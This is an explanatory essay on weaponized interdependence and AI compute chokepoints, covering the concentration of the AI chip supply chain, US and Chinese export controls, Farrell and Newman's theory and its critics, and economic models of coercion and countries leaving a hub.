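# Weaponized interdependence and the use of AI compute chokepoints for geopolitical coercion

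## Hubs, export controls and AI chips: the background

In November 2026 the United States and China each changed a control over something the other needs. Washington issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting, through data centres in third countries, advanced American AI chips that US law restricts them from buying. Later that month Beijing extended a pause in its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. Beijing imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier US chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

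Both governments could act this way because a few companies in a few countries supply most of what everyone else needs to build and run AI systems. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its authority over the hubs of a network to gather information on others or cut them off. Some AI safety researchers want governments to use their control of these hubs for safety, for instance to deny chips to reckless developers or to check that states keep an agreement. Would governments that justified a chip control on safety grounds then use it for trade war and strategic advantage? Would that drive other countries to leave the network, so that the control stops working for safety too?

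### The terms

A hub is a point through which most of a network's traffic or supply passes. Ports, payment-messaging services and chip factories can all be hubs. A chokepoint is a hub that someone can close to users who have no quick substitute. A state with authority over a hub can gather information from the traffic that passes through it, which is called the panopticon effect, and can limit or penalize others' use of it, which is called the chokepoint effect.

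A sanction is a penalty that a government imposes on a country, firm or person, such as an asset freeze or a ban on doing business, usually to punish conduct or change it. Secondary sanctions apply to firms in third countries that deal with the sanctioned party. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a good, software or technology to a foreign person or place. In principle, a sanction depends on the target, while an export control depends on the item and its destination. In practice the two overlap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, also keeps lists of named foreign companies. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. According to the law firm alert *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (Blank Rome,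 2025), BIS did so to align its policy with that of the Treasury office that administers US sanctions.

Decoupling means reducing dependence on a foreign-controlled network or supplier by replacing it, stockpiling or withdrawing. It can be partial, and a country can begin long before anyone cuts off its access.

Compute is the processing capacity, mainly from specialized chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means using control over those chips and data centres to set or enforce rules on AI.

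### The AI chip supply chain

Several industries handle an AI chip before anyone trains a model on it, and most of them have very few suppliers. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put most of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. It squares each supplier's share *s* of the market and adds up the squares:

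HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging of AI chips, so that step scores 10,000 × 0.9², or 8,100. When a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so the scores are lower bounds. Most of the underlying figures are market-research firms' estimates for 2025, and they change from quarter to quarter. The fabrication share comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*, which covers the first quarter of 2026.

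| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens (US, Germany) | 74% together | 2,030 | Akimitsu |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia (US) | 86% | no figure | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 73% | no figure | Counterpoint Research |
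| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% together | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Gallium | China | 99% | 9,804 | Akimitsu |

AI chip production starts with design, and Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei all design accelerators, the chips that do the repeated arithmetic of training and running models. Nvidia's 86% overstates its share of the world's existing AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Google's own designs account for almost 4 million of that. Google's designs alone would then make up nearly a fifth of the total, so Nvidia could not hold 86%.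 The higher figure probably describes chips sold on the open market.

The factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers. It needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML makes, to print the finest patterns. Some analysts think a factory could produce high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

TSMC's share of chip fabrication depends on how the market is defined. Among contract manufacturers, which make chips to other companies' designs, TrendForce put its 2025 share at 69.9%, with Samsung second at 7.2%, as Focus Taiwan reported. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected only 44% for 2026 in a wider market that also counts companies with factories for their own chips. Akimitsu puts 92% of the most advanced fabrication in Taiwan, but that figure rests on work from 2021, and the field has changed since. According to TechInsights' *McClean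 Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, 2 nanometre, to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. TechInsights also describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so a customer that lost access to TSMC would still struggle, as rivals with the right technology may have no room for a new client.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron supply all of it. Packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. TSMC also does nearly all of the packaging, so a company that has its processors made elsewhere may still depend on Taiwan for the last step.

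The United States has a wide lead in data centres, where finished chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5%. That count excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, which Washington's November rule covers.

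China's strength lies at the other end of the chain, in refined minerals such as gallium. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of the products that need it. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory, that a small rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a part, doubling its price would add about 0.1%. A manufacturer would hardly notice the increase but could not make the part without the metal, so the threat is refusal to supply. Akimitsu also points out that gallium has no ore deposits of its own. Producers recover it as a by-product of aluminium refining, and China has a near-monopoly because it built the refineries. Other countries could build them too, at a cost, but would find it much harder to build ASML's machines.

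A company's dominance gives a state control of a hub only if the state has authority over the company or its goods. ASML answers to the Dutch government and TSMC to Taiwan's. The US government nonetheless claims authority over many foreign-made chips because American software, tools or designs go into them. Its chokepoint therefore depends partly on foreign firms and governments, which have so far gone along with the claim.

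### Why compute attracts safety proposals

The fullest early case for using chips to govern AI came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give compute four properties:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, in large buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once.
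- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, with a handful of firms at the steps described above.

In their judgement, Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and human talent) high on none. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Trained models are also hard to contain, because thieves can copy them and run a single copy on fairly little hardware. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to watch the training stage, where the hardware is large and visible, as well as the use of finished models.

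Each property has limits, and Sastry and colleagues list several. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what runs in it. Better algorithms can reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, and some narrow systems that could do serious harm need little compute. Supply may also become less concentrated, and Sastry and colleagues name decoupling among the risks of compute governance.

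Suppose several states agree, for safety reasons, that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the limit. An inspector who knows how many chips of which type are at a site can work out how soon their owner could break the agreement. To learn what the chips are actually doing, the inspector also needs reports from the operator or a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that reports on or limits how the chip is used. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, mandatory reports from cloud companies and monitoring methods that protect customers' privacy. They also consider physical limits on how many chips can work together, and joint control, under which several parties must consent before a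 risky training run goes ahead. They disagree on which of these would be desirable, and they say that some still need basic research.

These measures would be just as useful to a government that wanted to hold back a rival's economy. A registry used to verify a training limit also shows who is building what and where, and a government that can withhold chips from a reckless developer can also withhold them from a competitor. Some proposals already come close to this kind of use. Sastry and colleagues explore, among other uses, redistributing AI development between countries and changing the overall pace of progress.

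No government has yet built a compute chokepoint for safety alone. Market forces concentrated the supply chain. ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and no competitor has matched them. Governments then imposed controls on these existing hubs, citing national security. BIS explained its chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as a way to deny China chips "critical for military advantage". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and also covered the weights of some AI models, came nearer to a safety measure. In the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration defended the rule by citing offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance, but also called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American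 rails". The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Recent chip controls concern the right technology but have a stated aim other than safety, so there is no direct record of how governments treat a chip control declared to be for safety. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from analogies with the dollar, payment messaging, undersea cables, nuclear fuel and satellite systems. The comparison is closest where a control began as protection against a shared danger, as with nuclear fuel, and Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. It is looser for payment messaging, which began as a commercial service.

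### Three tests for drift

An export control drifts when it comes to serve a different aim from the one first stated. Officials seldom announce this, so observers have to infer it from what officials do. It helps to ask whether the targets have widened, whether the government trades relief from the control for concessions unrelated to the original aim, and who can decide on a new use.

Adding targets is the easiest sign of drift to see and to misread. The November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for certain advanced items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. If that is right, the aim of the controls has not changed, even though they cover more countries.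 New targets are evidence of drift when they are unconnected to the original danger. For a limit on training runs, a clear sign would be a stricter threshold for one rival than for everyone else, or an extension to ordinary commercial chips.

Relief needs similar care, because a control that nobody can satisfy gives its target no reason to comply. A developer who accepts inspection should get its chips. Relief is harder to justify when it is granted in return for something unrelated to the danger. In September 2025, BIS introduced a rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies to reduce the risk of diversion, in which a listed company gets restricted goods through a firm it owns. That November, BIS (2025) suspended the rule for twelve months, after trade talks in which China paused its own limits on rare earth exports. Access to rare earths is also a security interest, but China's concession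 did nothing about diversion, and the subsidiaries were as able to pass goods along as they had been in September.

It matters who can decide on a new use for an export control, even before anyone abuses it. In the United States, the executive branch can do much of this on its own. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) records that the agency changed its licensing policy to match the following month. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced AI chips went further. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority,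 apparently believing that it needed one. It then issued the rule without the new law, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. When so few people can redirect a control, other countries have little reason to rely on its stated purpose, however sincere the officials who first wrote it. Requiring a legislature or several governments to consent to any new use would give them more reason, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

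## The theory of network coercion and its critics

Many scholars of international relations once expected economic ties to make coercion less useful, since a government that cuts off a trading partner also hurts its own firms. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye set out a well-known version of this view in *Power and Interdependence*. They accepted that a country with only one supplier was open to pressure, and that the United States looked, as a first approximation, like the hub of the world's networks. But they expected several hubs to compete and the imbalances to shrink as "structural holes" filled in. A structural hole is a gap between two groups that can deal with each other only through a go-between, whose advantage disappears once the groups connect directly.

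Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that the networks that carry money and data became more centralized as they grew, and that governments with authority over the centres learned to exploit them.

### How markets build hubs

Firms centralize networks because it saves them money. Connecting 100 banks to each other by private lines would take 4,950 lines, while connecting them all to one central service takes 100. Banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between them, to make those exchanges cheaper and safer, and its later dominance was an accident.

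Once a hub exists, several things help it grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. The service may be worth more to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. The organization in the middle also learns more about the business than anyone else, so others want to stay close to it. A rival therefore has to offer a better product and also persuade many users to move at about the same time. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, whose users had little reason to leave for a more private service while their friends stayed.

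Farrell and Newman distinguish weaponized interdependence from two older forms of economic power. A country with a big home market can threaten to close it, and a country that supplies something scarce can hold it back. In both cases the target can look for another partner. A network hub sits between third countries, so a state that controls it can also interfere in business between two foreigners who have no dealings with that state.

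### A worked example of hub growth

Take three hubs with 60, 30 and 10 members. Newcomers arrive one at a time and each joins one hub. Let the chance that a newcomer picks a hub with *s* members be

P = sᵃ / (60ᵃ + 30ᵃ + 10ᵃ)

where the exponent *a* sets how strongly size attracts people.

| Attraction grows with | Hub of 60 | Hub of 30 | Hub of 10 | Largest hub's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
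| the square root of size (a = ½) | 47% | 33% | 19% | falls |
| size (a = 1) | 60% | 30% | 10% | stays at 60% |
| the square of size (a = 2) | 78% | 20% | 2% | rises |

When newcomers choose in proportion to size, the largest hub gets 60% of them, the share it already had. After 100 newcomers, the expected sizes are 120, 60 and 20, so the expected shares are unchanged. In practice, chance will shift the shares a little, and over the long run the largest hub would settle between 50% and 70% in about 19 runs out of 20.

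If three hubs have 60, 30 and 10 members and their attraction grows with the square of their size, a newcomer has a 78% chance (3,600 / 4,600) of joining the largest, and that chance rises as the hub grows. If newcomers split exactly according to these changing odds, the hubs would have about 146, 43 and 11 members after 100 people joined, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would have risen from 4,600 to about 5,800. However many more people joined, the middle hub would never pass 60 members and the smallest would never pass 12.

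Farrell and Newman rely partly on models of "preferential attachment", in which newcomers favour well-connected members. In the simplest of these models, a newcomer's chance of connecting to a member is proportional to the number of connections that member already has. This produces very unequal networks, but largely because new members keep entering with few connections while old ones have had years to collect them. Among existing hubs, proportional choice only preserves the leader's relative lead. A market converges on one hub only if larger hubs attract a more than proportional share of new connections, through strong network effects or costs that fall steeply with scale. Farrell and Newman think such forces are common, but they do not measure them for any network.

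This gap may not matter much for coercion, since a state can do a lot of damage with a hub whose share stays at 60%, but it matters more for how long the power lasts. The square-root case is roughly the world that Keohane and Nye expected, and it can be distinguished from the others only with a record of shares over time. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold a rising share of the world's AI compute. This looks like growing concentration, but a spending boom among rich firms would produce the same pattern.

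### Who can use a hub

Most hubs ended up in rich countries, especially the United States, because American and other Western firms led in the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalization began. Farrell and Newman think only the United States, the European Union, increasingly China and perhaps one or two others benefit from weaponized interdependence, though other states can be disruptive.

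Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions (agencies, laws and the political freedom to use them) that can compel the hub's operator. A government may therefore have the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect, or the reverse. Both effects have precedents from before the First World War. They cite the economic historian Harold James on how British military planners could see from the country's position in trade, finance and insurance where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the flow. They also cite Nicholas Lambert on British plans to disrupt enemy economies by using a near monopoly over the communications behind world trade.

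American finance meets both conditions. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The European Union also has jurisdiction over SWIFT, but its members must agree unanimously on sanctions, and the EU has no equivalent of the Treasury's sanctions office. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted against Iran without American pressure.

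The United States had jurisdiction over the big internet platforms, which were American, and over much of the world's traffic, which crossed its territory, but it could use this position only for surveillance. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia, although in the headline of the magazine article behind the estimate, the figure is for all of Loudoun County. The National Security Agency could order technology companies to hand over foreigners' data under the PRISM programme. It also copied traffic in bulk with help from telecoms companies such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this "a home game for us".

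The US government seldom tried to cut anyone off from the internet. No agency had as much power over internet companies as the Treasury had over banks, and since the 1990s US policy had largely left the industry to regulate itself. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. When an official asked Twitter to postpone a maintenance shutdown during the 2009 protests in Iran, the request caused enough controversy that the government did not publicly repeat it.

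Farrell and Newman give both the legal and the strategic explanation, and it is hard to tell from this case which one held Washington back. Foreign users are much safer if it was the law, but one episode counts against the legal explanation. Summarizing research by Natasha Tusikov, Stuster (2021) reports in *The New Network Literature* that WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, lost its payment services, domain name and Amazon cloud storage after US pressure. If that is right, officials could get a user excluded by pressuring a few companies, whatever their legal powers. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a similar warning, because the agency issued it without the new law it had supported.

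Domestic limits do sometimes work. Farrell and Newman point out that citizens may resist new powers because they fear the government will later use them against people at home. Chip export controls fall on foreigners and a small number of exporters, so they are likely to meet less of this resistance.

### Limits, and the prediction of exit

Farrell and Newman expect some markets to be hard to weaponize, such as oil, which has enough buyers and sellers that no single point controls the trade. A country that trades little is also harder to monitor or coerce. Their two cases, which they call a "plausibility probe", are both networks in which strong hubs had already formed. The cases are good evidence that a government can turn a commercial hub into a weapon, but they cannot show how often governments with that ability use it.

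Farrell and Newman also expect heavy use of a hub for coercion to drive users away. Users stay locked in only while the benefits of the network outweigh the drawbacks of staying, and every threat adds to the drawbacks. Governments that fear a cut-off may withdraw, build alternatives or find hubs of their own to use in return, and companies may leave too. Following an argument by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, Farrell and Newman think the defection of US allies is the most plausible route to rapid change. Western European governments already control some important hubs and could credibly set up others. In 2019 they still gained more than they lost from American dominance, but some had begun to look for ways to pay Iran without going through the US financial system.

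Farrell and Newman do not estimate the breaking point, and they say that their argument gives no precise predictions of how rivals will respond. This makes the theory hard to test, because it is consistent with the evidence whether a network holds together or falls apart. Economists have since built formal models that try to locate the breaking point.

### What the critics argued

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman 2020) collects responses from scholars of finance, energy, technology and security. In his introduction, Drezner accepts that control of a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, because the state doesn't need a coalition, no rival can readily offer the target a substitute, and the state can target even its allies. But he sees no sign that coercion works better than it used to. When he wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions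 had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of secondary sanctions had worked on America's European allies.

Thomas Oatley's chapter on finance, in Stuster's summary, reports a more mixed record. Financial sanctions worked against terrorist groups and helped bring Iran into negotiations over its nuclear programme, but they did less against a stronger power such as Russia. The two accounts of Iran are more compatible than they seem, because the earlier campaign had European support, whereas the European Union resisted the later one. Drezner lists cooperation among several countries as a factor that makes sanctions more likely to work, and he thinks that control of a hub has left such factors largely unchanged. A government that used chips to try to force a policy change on China would face a target at least as strong as Russia, so it might get a trade war and few concessions.

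Drezner also thinks that hubs may depend on their users not expecting coercion. Users joined American financial networks before Washington had shown much interest in using them for coercion, and Treasury officials at first resisted such sanctions and were then surprised by how powerful they were. He cites Michael Mastanduno's chapter to argue that states don't always become able and willing to exploit a hub at the same time. Potential members are more wary when a state builds the network itself, which may be why Russia and China have had limited success with gas pipelines and transport links.

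SWIFT attracted members by being convenient, which would be hard for compute governance to replicate. Governments would set up a chip registry or inspection system openly as an instrument of control, and countries would know that when they decided whether to join. The system would have to attract members by offering terms they could trust.

Harold James took up the prediction of exit, arguing that a dominant state that keeps exploiting its hubs will push others to build alternatives. "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse," he writes. There was little evidence of such a shift when the book came out. Drezner describes Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". Europe created a special channel for trade with Iran, but many European companies left Iran anyway.

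Stuster has a more basic doubt about whether overuse causes exit at all. A rising power such as China would probably want its own networks and institutions even if the United States had never cut anyone off, and the mere possibility of a cut-off should be enough to worry it. He thinks it is unclear from the evidence how much of the movement away from American hubs comes from their abuse and how much from a general shift in power. Separating the two would require comparing countries that Washington threatened with similar countries that it left alone, or finding a sudden change in behaviour after a threat. Stuster's objection weakens the forecast more than the theory of coercion, since a state can exploit a hub regardless of why others leave it.

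Drezner also complains that writers now call almost everything "weaponized". He notes that Russia's attempts to use its gas network against its neighbours had uneven results, and that fears of China exploiting its hold on medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. He also thought that China had weakened its long-run position by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010. This last judgement has held up poorly, given the part rare earths played in the trade truce of November 2025.

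### Replies and revisions

In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, their closing chapter in the same book, Farrell and Newman agree that the term is used loosely. They reserve it for coercion and surveillance that work through the shared networks of the world economy, such as dollar clearing, messaging systems and fibre-optic cables. A government that refuses foreigners access to its own market is using a traditional sanction, so by their standard even an aggressive tariff is not weaponized interdependence.

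Farrell and Newman later revised their account of who holds this power. *The New Economic Security State* (2023) begins with a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who said that decades of liberalization had left dangerous dependencies in semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and medical equipment. The United States, which controlled the most hubs, had begun to worry about hubs controlled by others. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), they argue that the United States now has to defend itself against powers with chokepoints of their own. They treat the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025 as a sign of this change.

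Farrell's *Public Writing* lists a further essay from 2026, *The Chokepoint Trap*, written with Newman and Yeling Tan. According to its subtitle, the search for economic security "will end in geopolitical calamity". *Public Writing* also lists a February 2026 conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein traced a speech by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, to weaponized interdependence. Allied leaders have clearly taken up the idea, though discussing it in a speech is far short of building a rival network.

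These revisions bring back part of what Keohane and Nye expected. There are several hubs, and vulnerability runs in more than one direction. China needs lithography machines that it cannot yet match, and the United States needs gallium. But each market is still very lopsided, and the two imbalances do not cancel out, since each side can hurt the other at a different point. That may make both governments more careful, as the 2025 truce suggests, or it may give each a reason to gain control of more chokepoints before the next dispute.

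### How well the theory fits chips

Chips take up little space in the 2019 article. Farrell and Newman write that the US decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE appears to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. They concede that the case partly reflected a buyer's ordinary dependence on a single supplier. American controls go beyond that dependence because they also cover many foreign-made chips, so a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia can't simply order the same thing from Taiwan.

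Banks, however, join and stay in a payment network because other banks are in it. If 10 of 100 banks left SWIFT and set up their own service, each could reach only 9 others through it instead of 99, no matter how good the new software was. No bank wants to leave early, and a government that orders its own banks to leave cannot order their foreign partners to follow.

An AI chip works the same no matter who else has bought one. If a domestic chip is half as fast as an imported one, the buyer needs at least twice as many, along with more electricity and floor space. That is expensive, but it doesn't depend on what other countries decide. A large state can tell its companies to buy domestic chips and cover the extra cost itself. Partial success also helps, because every working factory reduces the need for imports, whereas a payment network with a tenth of the banks is of little use.

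The difficulty with chips is the engineering, because a country that wants to make everything at home has to master lithography, memory and packaging. Drezner suggests that technologies with very large fixed costs are less vulnerable to disruption, which favours the companies that already lead. Nvidia also benefits from some network effects, because programmers know its software and have written a great deal of code for it. Replacing the chip supply chain could easily take longer than setting up a new financial messaging service, but a country can do it without anyone else's agreement.

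Only a few states could pay to replace American chips with their own. A smaller country would mostly have to switch to another foreign supplier. Farrell and Newman made a similar point about the internet. They observed that China used state power to replace American platforms, and that this would be far harder for small states and liberal democracies.

Allies matter differently for chips than in Farrell and Newman's account of finance. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already have companies at essential steps of the chip supply chain, so they could weaken an American control by letting those companies sell, without building a rival system. Farrell and Newman's own rule is that governments have to cooperate when hubs are spread across several states, and cooperation has drawbacks. Stuster reports Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde's comparison of two fighter aircraft that several countries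 build together. When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, replacing the Turkish parts was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion. Germany annoyed Britain and France by blocking sales of the Eurofighter to Saudi Arabia.

The panopticon effect is weaker for chips than for payments. SWIFT handles every message, so its records show who is paying whom from day to day. A chip maker knows who bought a chip but may learn nothing more about it for years. If Washington stops sales, the chips a country has already installed keep running, so a cut-off limits the growth of its computing capacity but does not stop current work. Rented compute is closer to SWIFT, because the cloud company deals with its customer continuously and can end the service at once.

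Hardware-enabled mechanisms would make purchased chips more like rented ones. They would help inspectors, but they would also let whoever controls them monitor, and perhaps switch off, chips that are now out of the seller's reach. This would give foreign buyers one more reason to make their own chips.

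## Economic models of coercion and exit

Farrell and Newman expected governments that overuse a hub to drive its users away, but they could not say how much use is too much. Economists have tried to answer this with formal models in which each government does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, modelled how a powerful state coerces foreign firms and governments. Their follow-up, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), examines how countries defend themselves when they expect to be coerced.

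Economists studied this subject long before the term "weaponized interdependence" existed. In 1945 Albert Hirschman published a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) credits him with the point that both sides can gain from trade while one of them needs it much more. Hirschman also devised what became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which he meant for measuring concentration among countries, not companies. Counted by company, cloud infrastructure scores only 1,410 in Akimitsu's figures. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all under US jurisdiction, and a single supplier with their combined 63% share would add 3,969 points.

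### Players and moves

The basic model in Clayton and colleagues' *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* has one hegemon, the United States, and many identical foreign countries. The hegemon owns the hub, which is American financial services. Each foreign country has a government and financial firms, and the firms can buy services from the hub or from a domestic alternative. The hub's service improves as more firms worldwide use it. The alternative also improves with use, but only firms in its own country can use it.

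The game has three stages:

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and limits on what its own firms buy. It cannot change them later.
2. The hub owner makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can demand money, restrictions on the firm's purchases or, in the fuller version of the model, political concessions. It cuts off any firm that refuses.
3. Firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

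A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hub after it has followed any restrictions, T is its payment to the hub owner, and V₀ is its profit without the hub. Economists call this a participation constraint. The hub owner has no legal authority over the firm, so the gap between V and V₀ is the most it can take. Secondary sanctions work this way, since a foreign bank can either comply or lose its American business.

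A hub owner can widen the gap by threatening several things at once. Clayton and colleagues cite China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods, so a borrower who defaults may lose all of them. The threat can also include foreign firms that buy from the hub owner's companies. Washington's claim over foreign-made chips is similar, because a Chinese chip designer that falls out with Washington can also lose its Taiwanese manufacturer.

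The hub owner in the model pressures individual firms, and each firm ignores how its choice affects the rest of its country. In a paper for the centenary of Chile's central bank, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare this with pressure on governments. A hub owner that coerces a government loses some of the advantage of pressuring firms individually, but the government may be able to influence firms that the hub owner cannot reach.

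The hub owner can also widen the gap by weakening the alternative, and it may start well before it makes any demands. In the model, it pushes foreign firms to use more of its service, and less of their domestic alternative, than would be best for the world. Clayton and colleagues argue that China can gain power by subsidizing its manufactured exports, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building factories. By this logic, an American official who wanted leverage over Chinese AI companies in 2030 would sell them plenty of chips today.

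John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor's *Strategic (Dis)Integration* (2024) also deals with the moves before coercion begins. Clayton and colleagues describe it as focusing on how the hegemon builds offensive power. Becko and O'Connor's *Strategic Resilience* takes the perspective of a small country that expects a larger partner to use tariffs to win concessions. The small country's best preparation depends on how far the two countries disagree about those concessions. If they agree, disagree slightly or disagree very strongly, the small country subsidizes investment to get better prices for its trade over time. This is an ordinary commercial motive, so even a severe political disagreement need not make independence worthwhile.

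### A worked example

Suppose a country earns 100 with the hub and 60 without it. The hub owner can charge it up to 40. If the country spends 15 in advance on an alternative that raises its earnings without the hub to 80, the hub owner can charge it only up to 20.

| | No alternative | Alternative built |
|---|---|---|
| Hub owner makes no demand | 100 | 85 |
| Hub owner takes all it can | 60 | 65 |

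If the country expects coercion with probability *p*, the alternative saves it 20*p* on average. It should invest if

20p > 15, or p > 0.75

Clayton and colleagues' model has no such probability, because its governments know that the demand will come. Adding it shows why a worried government may still do nothing. If it thinks coercion is 50% likely, it would have to spend 15 to save an average of 10. This may partly explain why Drezner found so little movement away from the dollar in 2020.

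The country in the example builds the alternative but keeps using the hub, so the alternative only improves the country's bargaining position. The country and the hub owner now have 85 to divide, down from 100.

### Why exits spread

Suppose a second country shares the work and the cost to each falls from 15 to 5. The threshold probability of coercion then falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so two governments that each put the chance of coercion at 50% would invest together, though neither would invest alone. Splitting the 15 evenly would cost each country 7.5 and give a threshold of 0.375, so a cost of 5 assumes that cooperation also saves money, for instance through longer production runs.

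Exit spreads differently in the model of Clayton and colleagues, where nobody can share an alternative across borders. Each departure makes the hub less useful to the remaining countries and so gives them more reason to leave, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop".

In a simple example, four countries each earn 100 from using a hub, and each departure lowers this by 20 for those that remain. A country that leaves pays 15 for an alternative that earns 80, so it nets 65. Two of the countries are sure that the hub owner will coerce them. They would keep only 60 if they stayed and gave in, so they leave. The other two put the chance of coercion at 50%. They expected to earn 80 while everyone was in, and would still have expected 70 after one departure. After two departures they expect only 60 from staying, which is less than the 65 they can get outside, so they leave as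 well. Because the first two feared coercion, the other two's expected earnings have fallen by 15 each, and the hub owner has lost all its customers.

In the basic model, every country subsidizes its own service and bans the hub's. The hub owner would take the whole gain from using the hub anyway, so a country loses nothing by leaving. Every purchase from the hub also takes business from the domestic service, which makes that service worse and weakens the country's position. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. They expect that in more realistic versions of the model countries would still tend to leave the hub, but would not break with it completely.

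Clayton and colleagues prove that all countries, including the hub owner, do worse in this outcome than they would if no state could coerce. In the basic model, the foreign countries still do better by all leaving than by all submitting, because banning the hub is each country's best policy and earns it the same whatever the others do. In the general version, however, defensive policies can leave every country worse off, because each government ignores the damage its withdrawal does to the others.

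A chip, unlike a payment service, keeps its value when other buyers leave, so the AI chip market probably depends more on shared costs than on the doom loop. A chip factory is enormously expensive, and each new customer spreads the cost. If a Chinese chip maker won buyers in other countries, it could improve its product more cheaply, which would make it easier for the next country to switch. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* lists AI among the industries where economies of scale will create dependence, but Clayton and colleagues do not model it separately.

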